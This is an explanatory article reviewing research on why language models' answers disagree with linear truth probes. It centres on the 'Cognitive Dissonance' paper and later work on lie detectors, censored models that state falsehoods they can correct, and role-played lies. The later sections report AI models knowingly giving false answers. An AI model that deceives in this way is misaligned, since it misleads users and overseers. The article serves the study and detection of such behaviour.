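# Why language model outputs disagree with truth probes: the study by Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas

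## What are the two ways of asking a language model whether something is true?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a piece of text. Researchers have two ways to check whether such a model can tell true statements from false ones. They can query the model by asking it a question and looking at the probabilities of the possible answers. Or they can probe it by training a small separate classifier on the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the text. The two methods sometimes disagree, and probes tend to be more accurate. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) investigated the reasons for this in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

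Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Andreas, all of MIT, published the paper in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They examine one possible explanation for the disagreement between a model's outputs and a probe: the model is lying, because it "knows" the truth that the probe finds but says something else.

A result from half a year earlier fits this explanation rather badly. In *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis that Andreas and Hadfield-Menell supervised, Liu (2023) found that a probe on the model's last hidden layer improved accuracy by lowering the confidence in wrong answers. The probe was less effective at changing the model's behaviour and driving it towards right answers.

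### Querying

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

Multiplying the probabilities a language model assigns to a statement's tokens is a poor test of whether the statement is true, because long sentences and rare words lower the product either way. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give an example from OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook. The model assigns a probability of $6.6\times10^{-16}$ to the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" and $2.7\times10^{-10}$, about 400,000 times as much, to the shorter, false sentence "Humans don't need water".

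Querying gets round most of this by holding the question fixed and comparing a few short answers. Write $p(a\mid q)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ after question $q$. The model will also put some probability on tokens that are not answers at all, so one divides by the total for the allowed answers $A$:

$$P_{\text{query}}(a\mid q)=\frac{p(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a'\in A}p(a'\mid q)}$$

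*Cognitive Dissonance* uses the example question "Is Sting a police officer?" The correct answer is "no", since Sting is a musician. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. Only "yes" and "no" count as answers, so their probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.90, which gives 0.78 for "yes" and 0.22 for "no". By this method the model is wrong and fairly confident, presumably because Sting sang in a band called The Police.

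### Probing

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. OPT-6.7b has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state. Any information that affects the answer therefore has to pass through the hidden states, which also carry a lot of information that doesn't affect it.

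To build a probe, researchers run the model on a question together with a candidate answer and record the hidden state $h(q,a)$. They do this for many pairs and label each one correct or incorrect. Then they fit a logistic regression, which looks for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$P_{\text{probe}}(a\text{ is correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(q,a)+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the correct pairs and near 0 for the incorrect ones. The probe is linear in the sense that it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and then squashes the result into a probability. The model itself stays exactly as it was.

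For Sting, the probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct, which means that the weighted sum came to about −2.2. If "yes" is wrong then "no" is right, so the probe in effect puts 0.9 on the correct answer where the query put 0.22. (Strictly speaking, a probe scores each answer on its own, and nothing makes its scores for "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search, a way of training probes without labels, builds that requirement in.)

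Besides reading from different places in the model, the two methods use different text. The query uses the model's state after the question, while the probe uses its state after the question and a proposed answer, and judging a proposed answer can be easier than producing one.

### Calibration

Both methods produce probabilities, so we can check whether each method's confidence matches its accuracy. If a method assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of its answers to 100 questions, and about 70 of those answers are right, it is calibrated at that level. If it had assigned them a probability of 0.95 instead, it would be overconfident, although its accuracy would be the same.

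A method can be well calibrated without being accurate. If half the statements in a set are true, a method that assigns 0.5 to every statement is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones are true. A single case also can't show whether a method is calibrated. The 0.78 for "yes" on Sting is a mistake, but even a calibrated method is wrong about 22% of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 0.78.

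To get one number for a whole test, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence $x_i$ with the fraction $y_i$ that turned out right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten equally full bins and average the gaps:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |y_i-x_i|$$

They found that large models at Anthropic had small errors of this kind on multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt labeled each option with a letter and the model answered with a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

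### From a gap in accuracy to a lie

In a talk also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a model's answers are right 70% of the time and a probe on the same model is right 75% of the time. The interpretation that Casper wants to "put on trial" is that on about 5% of the questions, the model represents the truth internally but outputs something false, and the probe catches these cases.

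A difference in average accuracy isn't enough to show that a model is lying. If the probe leads by five points, it could be right on five questions in a hundred that the model gets wrong, with no cases of the reverse. But it could also be right on twenty that the model gets wrong, and wrong on fifteen that the model gets right. The probe also counts as the winner on a question where it gives the right answer a probability of 0.52 and the query gives it 0.48, a difference too small to call a lie. Liu and colleagues therefore go through the disagreements question by question and look at how confident the probe and the query each were.

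They attribute the "models lie" reading to three earlier papers. The three differ a good deal in how far they support it.

The study by Kadavath and colleagues fits least well. They had models answer questions and then asked each model whether its own answer was true. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers that it rated as more than 50% likely to be true were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. So a model can give a wrong answer and then rate it as probably false, which looks a little like knowing better. But the rating also comes from querying the model, so the contradiction is between two outputs.

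Their other method predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the fraction that were correct. The researchers added a small classifier on top of the model and fine-tuned the whole model along with it, so this is not a probe on an unchanged model. The classifier also does not judge whether a particular statement is true. The paper lists as a limitation that it does not address models that learn to behave deceptively.

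Azaria and Mitchell, whose title refers to lying, trained a classifier on a model's hidden states for true and false statements about five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer it averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They write that a model "might 'know'" that a statement it has just generated is false.

However, their explanation of why a model generates such statements doesn't involve deceit. A model commits to one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", there is hardly any true way to finish the sentence. The correct answer may also have many phrasings that split its probability, so that a single wrong phrasing is more likely than any one of them. And most systems draw tokens at random, which sometimes produces a false statement. In the Pluto case, the falsehood shows up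 in the hidden state only after the word that caused it.

There are also reasons to discount the size of their gap. The classifier has three hidden layers, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe, and the queries it beat did little better than the 50% that guessing gives. OPT-6.7b reached at most 52% accuracy when asked outright whether a statement was true, and about 54% when also given a few worked examples. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the classifier was 64% accurate at its best layer, or 71% after the researchers tuned its threshold. GPT-4 reached 84% on the same sentences when simply asked about them.

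Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced these results but objected to the data. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in a random wrong value, which gives sentences a model is unlikely to write by itself, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They also did not check whether the model knew each fact. With more realistic falsehoods, Servedio and colleagues found that generalisation to text written by the model itself "remains challenging".

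Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, come closest to the claim being examined. They distinguish a truthful model, whose statements are true, from an honest one, whose statements match what it believes. They look for a direction in the hidden states that separates true answers from false ones. Unlike logistic regression, their method finds this direction without labels, by taking the main axis along which pairs of hidden states differ. It uses labels only to choose the layer and the sign. They tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in three ways: by the usual scoring of answer probabilities, by asking the model to rate in words how true each answer was, and by reading the hidden states.

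| Llama 2 chat model | Usual scoring | Rating in words | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

They say the low scores in the first column come largely from cases where "the model knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness". They call the model dishonest in those cases, so the attribution is fair here.

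The middle column complicates that conclusion, because asking for a rating in words is also a query. The ratings recover 29 of the 40 points between the usual scoring and the best hidden-state reading for the 70B model, 14 of 18 for the 13B model, and almost none for the 7B model. Zou and colleagues reasonably take the ratings as further evidence of an internal concept of truth. But the ratings also show that the two larger models can give better answers when asked in a different format, so the size of the gap between a model's outputs and its hidden states depends on the query.

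They do have evidence that a gap in accuracy can't provide. They changed the 13B model's hidden states while it was running, using the difference between its states when told to be truthful and when told to be untruthful. This raised its score under the usual scoring from 35.9% to 54.0%.

### What a successful probe leaves open

That kind of experiment matters because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls this a main limitation. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's accuracy measures what one can extract from the hidden states, not whether the model uses that information to predict the next token. *Cognitive Dissonance* also has a footnote on the limits of probing. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that a probe may pick up something that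 is only correlated with the property of interest.

Zou and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the same type of probe as Liu and colleagues. They were studying how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, rather than truth, and compared several ways of finding a direction for this concept in the hidden states. Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all.

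The evidence for truth itself is newer. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to answer falsely and split its hidden states into thousands of components. They listed the 100 components that a truth probe weighted most and the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The lists shared 12 components. Removing shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips from shared components went from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts, so removing them did not make the answers more honest.

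*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a starker case in the model Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. The researchers then erased the probe's direction from the hidden states on 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the correct word. This didn't restore the correct word on any of the prompts, but erasing the direction for the false word instead restored the correct word on 11 of them.

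Erasing a direction is also an imperfect test, because the same information may be elsewhere in the hidden state. Zou and colleagues found one direction that steered the model well when they strengthened it, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

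## Why did the probes score higher than the models' own answers?

Liu and colleagues compared querying and probing on two models that were already old in 2023. OpenAI's GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, from the open-source group EleutherAI, has 6 billion. Neither was trained to follow instructions or please users, so that kind of training can't explain why their answers were worse than the probes'.

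Liu and colleagues used three datasets. BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) has yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. SciQ has multiple-choice science questions, and for each one Liu and colleagues kept the right answer and one wrong answer (a "distractor"). CREAK (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote about well-known people and things, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick.

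Liu and colleagues queried the models with a single prompt template for each dataset. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the final token. They trained the probes on each dataset's training split, which has about 9,400 labelled questions for BoolQ and 10,176 labelled claims for CREAK.

The probes were generally more accurate than the queries, but on BoolQ both scored close to the 62% that a method would get by always answering "yes". A lead on BoolQ also doesn't necessarily come from knowledge of the answers, since BERT, an older Google model, reached 66.7% when Clark and colleagues fine-tuned it on the passages without the questions. On CREAK, querying was about as accurate as guessing, which gives about 50%. It scored 51.1% with GPT2-XL and 50.4% with GPT-J.

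### Does calibration explain the lead?

*Cognitive Dissonance* attributes much of the probes' higher score to better calibration. In the paper's plot of confidence against accuracy, the probes were closer to the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration, than the queries were. On this account, the probes scored higher mostly because they handled uncertain questions better, not because they were confidently right more often.

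Better calibration doesn't always change accuracy. With two possible answers, a method picks the one it gives a probability above 1/2, so its accuracy changes only when a probability crosses 1/2.

Suppose half the statements in a test are true, and a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for every true statement and 0.6 for every false one. With a threshold of 0.5, it calls every statement true and scores 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Moving the threshold to 0.7 raises its score to 100%. If we instead keep the threshold at 0.5 and make the model more confident, so that 0.8 becomes 0.95 and 0.6 becomes 0.75, its calibration changes but its answers stay the same. Making it less confident doesn't help either, as long as both probabilities stay above 0.5.

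Kadavath and colleagues have a real example of a correction that leaves the answers alone. Models that they had fine-tuned on human preferences were very badly calibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Raising the temperature to $T$ divides the log-odds between two answers by $T$:

$$\log\frac{P'(\text{true})}{P'(\text{false})}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

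Dividing by 2.5 can't turn a positive number into a negative one. In the example above, the 0.8 and the 0.6 would become about 0.64 and 0.54, and the model would still call everything true.

So miscalibration can explain the probes' lead in accuracy only if it includes an offset, meaning a general tilt towards one answer. Liu and colleagues don't separate offsets from plain overconfidence. Conclusions about each are therefore inferences from their numbers and from later work, not findings of the study.

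There is a good reason to expect offsets. For a one-word answer, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out, a query is itself a linear classifier on the last hidden state. Each word in the vocabulary has its own list of output weights, and if $u$ is the list for "yes" minus the list for "no", then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=u\cdot h(q)$$

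and the model answers "yes" whenever this is positive. A probe computes $w\cdot h(q,a)+b$. Training fits the constant $b$ to the task, and so puts the probe's threshold in a sensible place. Nobody fits a constant for the query. If "yes" is simply a likelier word than "no" after a certain prompt, nothing corrects for it.

### Offsets on CREAK, and what they leave over on SciQ

A score near 50% on CREAK could mean that the model's probabilities contain no information about which claims are true. It could also mean that they rank true claims above false ones, but nearly all fall on the same side of 1/2. In CREAK's development set, 691 of the 1,371 claims are true, so always answering "true" would score 50.4%, exactly GPT-J's score. This match suggests that GPT-J may have answered "true" almost every time, but random guessing on that many claims would also usually score within a point or two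 of 50%. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing how often GPT-J answered "true" and how well its probabilities ranked the claims.

Villuri and colleagues made those measurements on newer models. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, 1,200 logic problems, each with some premises and a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and each of the rest had one edit that made it wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time on types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

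Most of the 40-point gap between the query and the probe came from an offset rather than hidden knowledge. The researchers fitted a single number, a new threshold for the difference between "yes" and "no", and the query's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, closing 31 of the 40 points. They got the same 81% without any labels by placing the threshold at the median, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

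The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen3, with the model restricted to answering "yes" or "no". A ranking score is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any threshold.

| Qwen3 model | Query accuracy | Query accuracy, fitted threshold | Query ranking | Probe ranking |
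|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The offset is a problem only in the smallest model. In the two larger models, the threshold is already about right, and the probe ranks conclusions only slightly better than the query does.

Offsets don't always account for this much of the gap. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model logic problems with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. On a test with unfamiliar vocabulary, the model answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 problems and scored 33%. The researchers then added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false", choosing constants that made the three answers about equally common on a separate set of problems. This correction used no labels and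 raised accuracy to 60%, fixing 371 wrong answers and making 102 right ones wrong. A probe on the same model reached 83%, so about 23 of the original 50 points between the model's answers and the probe remained.

I would expect GPT-J's failure on CREAK to be partly of this kind, but neither study tested GPT-J or CREAK.

An offset can explain much less on SciQ, because the right answer and the distractor are different phrases in every question, so there is no fixed "yes" or "true" for a model to be biased towards. Querying can still be biased towards short or common phrases, but that bias changes from question to question, and no single threshold removes it. The probe can score higher on SciQ only if it ranks some right answers above their distractors where querying ranks them below. Calibration in the sense of the plot doesn't explain that difference in ranking.

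### A trained probe against an untrained query

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the dataset, while the query is zero-shot. In the talk *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper treats this difference as the root cause, saying that training on the task makes the probe better calibrated and therefore more accurate.

To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on each dataset. The probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ, but trailed the fine-tuned model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. In the talk, Casper relies heavily on this result to conclude that a probe's lead probably doesn't reveal hidden knowledge, and to warn against "privileging mechanistic solutions over non-mechanistic solutions", that is, favouring methods just because they look inside the model.

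The control shows that a probe has no general advantage over a model's outputs once both have been trained. It is weaker evidence about why the original queries did worse, because it replaces a comparison that favoured the probe with one that favours the query. A probe on GPT2-XL fits 1,601 numbers and leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning can adjust all 1.5 billion weights and change the hidden states themselves.

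Training on a dataset can also teach patterns that have little to do with what the model knew. Onoe and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CREAK that uses only which words a claim contains. It reached 60.2% accuracy on the development set, about ten points above both models' zero-shot queries. Claims with "and" or "many" are more often true, and claims with "not" or "only" are more often false. When the researchers wrote pairs of true and false claims with nearly the same wording, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52%. Probes and fine-tuned models can learn the same patterns, so part of their lead over zero-shot queries may come from how crowdworkers write.

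Villuri and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the premises from their logic problems. A probe still scored 0.817 at ranking the conclusions, compared with 0.962 with the premises, even though the conclusions no longer had anything to follow from. Many of the invalid conclusions evidently sounded implausible on their own.

A fairer control would help the query slightly without changing the model's weights. Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples into the prompt of Qwen3-0.6B, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, about as much as the fitted threshold had. The examples moved the average gap between "yes" and "no" from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, and largely preserved the order in which the model ranked the conclusions. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, matching the probe.

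### Combining the query and the probe

If the probe simply had a better version of the same information, adding the query to it wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues checked this with an ensemble, a weighted average of the two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{ens}}=\lambda P_{\text{query}}+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{probe}}$$

Liu and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on 500 validation examples. The ensemble improved accuracy in four of the six combinations of model and dataset.

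Averaging helps when the two methods are unsure about different questions. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and there are two questions. On the first, the query gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.4. On the second, the query gives it 0.45 and the probe 0.8. Each method alone gets one question wrong, but the averages are 0.65 and 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right. Plain overconfidence does matter here. If the query had given the right answer to the second question 0.05 instead of 0.45, it would still have been wrong on its own, but the average would have fallen to 0.425 and the ensemble would have been wrong too.

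The gains were small. On SciQ they were 0.9 and 1.9 points for the two models. These are less than half of the probe's lead over the query in the paper's reported results, although its text describes them as nearly as large as that lead.

Liu and colleagues also take the ensemble's success as a sign that the models encode some information about truth non-linearly. They reason that a linear probe should already have found everything that is linearly encoded, so whatever the query adds must be encoded in some other way. This argument is weaker because the query and the probe read different hidden states. The probe's state also reflects a proposed answer, so each state could contain linearly encoded information that the other lacks. Since a query for a one-word answer is linear in its hidden state, the ensemble may only be combining two linear classifiers with different inputs. A probe fitted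 to a limited number of examples will also miss some of the linear information in its own state. Supporting the claim about encoding would require training linear and non-linear probes on the same states and comparing them.

### How far can one prompt be trusted?

*Cognitive Dissonance* uses one template per dataset for its query scores, and for small models the choice of template can matter a lot. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a separate threshold to each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2. Arbitrary labels caused a failure that no threshold can correct. When the model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A"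 for an invalid one, one ordering of the options produced a ranking that was almost perfectly backwards.

The best current models are much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts. The cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Three prompts asked how likely a given answer was, and the other thirteen asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

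For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume that the chance of the model choosing "yes" rises with its belief $z$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ is a separate offset for each prompt, so two prompts can produce different answers from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions order pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

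They also tested how much they could learn from one prompt. For the best models, asking once for a numerical probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that they got from all the other answers together. For weak models it recovered much less. Weaker models also changed their decisions with the framing, and often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. Framing had little effect on the strongest model they examined closely, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The weakest was Gemma 3 4B, which is far more recent than GPT2-XL or GPT-J, so a single template was probably a poor measure of what those two older models could express.

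A single answer can depend on chance even when the model is consistent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Their method uses only outputs, so a model that gave the same false answer in every format would look coherent. Only a comparison with the model's hidden states could show whether they contained something different.

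## How much of the disagreement looks like deception?

To see how often the query and the probe firmly contradicted each other, Liu and colleagues placed each question in a square. One side of the square is the probability that the query gives the correct answer, and the other is the probability that the probe gives it. They cut both sides at 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 a method is confidently right, below 1/3 it is confidently wrong, and in between it is uncertain. This makes nine cells:

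| | Query confidently wrong | Query uncertain | Query confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In psychology, "confabulation" means filling a gap in memory with something invented, without intending to deceive. "Heterogeneity" here means that the two methods do well on different questions.

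The Sting question falls in the "deception" cell, because the query gives the correct answer 0.22 and the probe gives it 0.9. Here are five more questions, with invented probabilities for the correct answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Query | Probe | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Nile in Africa? | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | Agreement |
| Did Mozart write operas? | Yes | 0.55 | 0.85 | Heterogeneity |
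| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | 0.15 | 0.50 | Model confabulation |
| Do bats lay eggs? | No | 0.50 | 0.20 | Probe confabulation |
| Is the Moon larger than Mercury? | No | 0.80 | 0.25 | Probe error |

The cutoffs are crude near the middle. If the query gives the correct answer a probability of 0.36 and the probe gives it 0.64, they favor opposite answers but count as agreeing because both are classed as uncertain. If the query gives it 0.32 and the probe 0.34, they count as disagreeing even though the probabilities are nearly equal. The "deception" and probe error cells don't have this problem, because a question falls in them only if the two probabilities differ by more than 1/3.

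### Where the disagreements fell

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare. When the query and the probe disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain, which makes the case confabulation or heterogeneity. CREAK was the exception. It had many "deception" cases, but it also had many probe errors, where the query was confidently right and the probe confidently wrong. (Liu and colleagues show the shares as bars, without percentages.)

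In the talk *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper says that if models were deceptive and probes were catching it, a notable cluster of questions should appear in the "deception" corner. Instead, the plots tended to be roughly symmetrical about the diagonal, meaning that questions where the probe does better are balanced by others where the query does better by a similar margin. Perfect symmetry would make the two methods equally accurate, so the probes' lead must come from the plots not being perfectly symmetrical.

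The symmetry is better evidence against lying than the small number of "deception" cases is. Lying would produce cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong, but there is no obvious reason it would also produce the reverse.

The BoolQ result is less informative than it looks, because both methods scored close to what always answering "yes" would score. Two methods that tend to answer "yes" will make many of the same mistakes, and these count as agreement whatever the reason for them.

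Liu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with sparse probes, which use only some of the numbers in the hidden state. An ordinary probe uses all of them, so it can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training data. The distribution of disagreements stayed much the same except when the probes were extremely sparse, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on access to the whole hidden state. A probe that uses very few numbers may be too weak to make many confident predictions.

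### How the "deception" cell fills up without any deception

Suppose a query is confidently wrong on 40% of questions and a probe is confidently right on 50%. If the two are independent, $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, so 20% of the questions would be in the "deception" cell even if the model were hiding nothing.

In practice the two methods are probably not independent. Both depend on the same model, so they should tend to get the same questions right, which pushes the share below 20%. A share well above the product would be more interesting, because it would mean that querying fails especially often on questions the probe gets right. The paper does not make this comparison.

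A tilt towards one answer could produce something like the CREAK result. About half of CREAK's claims are false, so a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for every claim would be confidently wrong on about half of them and confidently right on the rest. If a probe is confidently right on 50% of claims, uncertain on 30% and confidently wrong on 20%, whether the claims are true or false, about 25% of the claims land in the "deception" cell and 10% in the probe error cell. Onoe and colleagues' examples of false claims include one that François Mitterrand became a Texas senator in 2001. The model would call this claim true only because it calls every claim true.

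The real queries on CREAK may have had such a tilt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts could change the distribution of disagreements. A prompt that removed a tilt would move questions out of both corners.

Biases of this kind are common in newer models too, though not always towards "yes" or "true". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "no" on yes/no questions in all the open models it tested. On a different task with numbered options, Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were usually less biased. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a human-like tendency to agree and found that models lean towards "no" even when "no" means agreeing. In English, changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of "no" answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

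### Is the cell "necessary but insufficient"?

Liu and colleagues say that cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's answer to a query is confidently wrong are "necessary but insufficient" for concluding that a model believes one thing and says another.

Liu and colleagues are right that disagreement between a model's output and a probe is not enough to show deception. The model may lean towards one answer, or it may repeat a misconception because people repeat it in the training text. A probe trained on labelled examples may still mark the misconception as false, perhaps from the wording alone.

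Imitation can have the same effect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test around a game in which false answers earn points. In each round, the prompt gives a question and its correct answer, such as that 7 is a prime number. After 16 rounds with nearly all false answers, the model assigns almost all of the probability to the next false answer. This happened in all 100 test pairs. On Llama 3.3 70B, two probes from earlier work still ranked the correct answers above the false ones perfectly. With a sensible threshold, these questions would fall in the "deception" cell, even though the user supplied the correct answers and the rules rewarded false ones.

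*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) therefore counts a wrong answer as deception only if there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. *Rift* (2026) compares a deceptive model with a "naive liar", a control model fine-tuned to give the same wrong answers but without any honest training. The naive liar is supposed to have no representation of the truth, so any internal difference between the two models should reflect a conflict between the deceptive model's answers and what it represents as true. This only works for facts that the control model hasn't already learned from other text.

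The claim that deception must fall in this cell is harder to defend, because it holds only if the probe detects the model's belief with high confidence. Suppose a model represents the correct answer but confidently gives a different one. If the probe assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the question counts as model confabulation. If the probe misses the representation and assigns the correct answer 0.2, the question counts as agreement.

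Some deceptive answers would also be counted in other categories even if the probe read the model's beliefs perfectly. A model that knew the answer but pretended to be unsure would fall under heterogeneity. A model that held a false belief but gave the accepted answer would look like a probe error, since the grid compares both methods with the facts and not with each other. So a low count of "deception" cases does not rule out deception, although it is evidence against the claim that the probe's lead comes from catching lies.

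All of this assumes that a model has beliefs. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* rejects some arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, but treats whether they do as a largely empirical question.

### Models that hide what they can say

Testing whether the cell catches deception requires cases with independent evidence of what the model knows. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Censored models come closer than most to providing such examples, because researchers don't have to train them to lie for the experiment.

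Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the final test. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied over 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one fact in 36.6% of its answers, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 45.4%. These rates apply to questions chosen because they produce falsehoods.

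The evidence that the models had the correct information when they answered wrongly comes from their other answers. The smaller model answered each question ten times. Before fine-tuning, it gave the correct fact more often than it contradicted it for 26.5% of the facts. After fine-tuning that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, this rose to 73.2%. The fine-tuning data did not contain the facts, so the model must already have had them.

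Casademunt and colleagues then tried to detect the false answers. They used a probe trained on pairs in which the model gives the same true statement, once after being told to give accurate information and once after being told to give false information. They also showed each model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was correct. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on truthful answers and on untruthful ones.

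| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Model judges its own answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

For the larger model, the probe raised too many false alarms. It flagged 85.7% of the untruthful answers, but also 43.0% of the truthful ones. When the model judged its own answers, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones.

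Liu and colleagues expected their taxonomy to stay useful, and this study partly supports them. Models do sometimes state falsehoods about things they can describe correctly, so a category for this is worth having. But researchers using the grid find the contradiction by comparing a query with a probe, and here a second query exposed it at least as well. The same question could count as "deception" if the query were the censored answer, or as agreement if it were the model's judgement of that answer. The category would be more useful if researchers recorded several queries per question.

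### Models playing a part

Role-play raises the separate question of whose beliefs the probe should read. A model told to play a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round, then say that it is round once the instruction is removed. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant character. The flat-earther's answers are lies by this definition, although the researchers describe such outputs as "not clear examples of deception".

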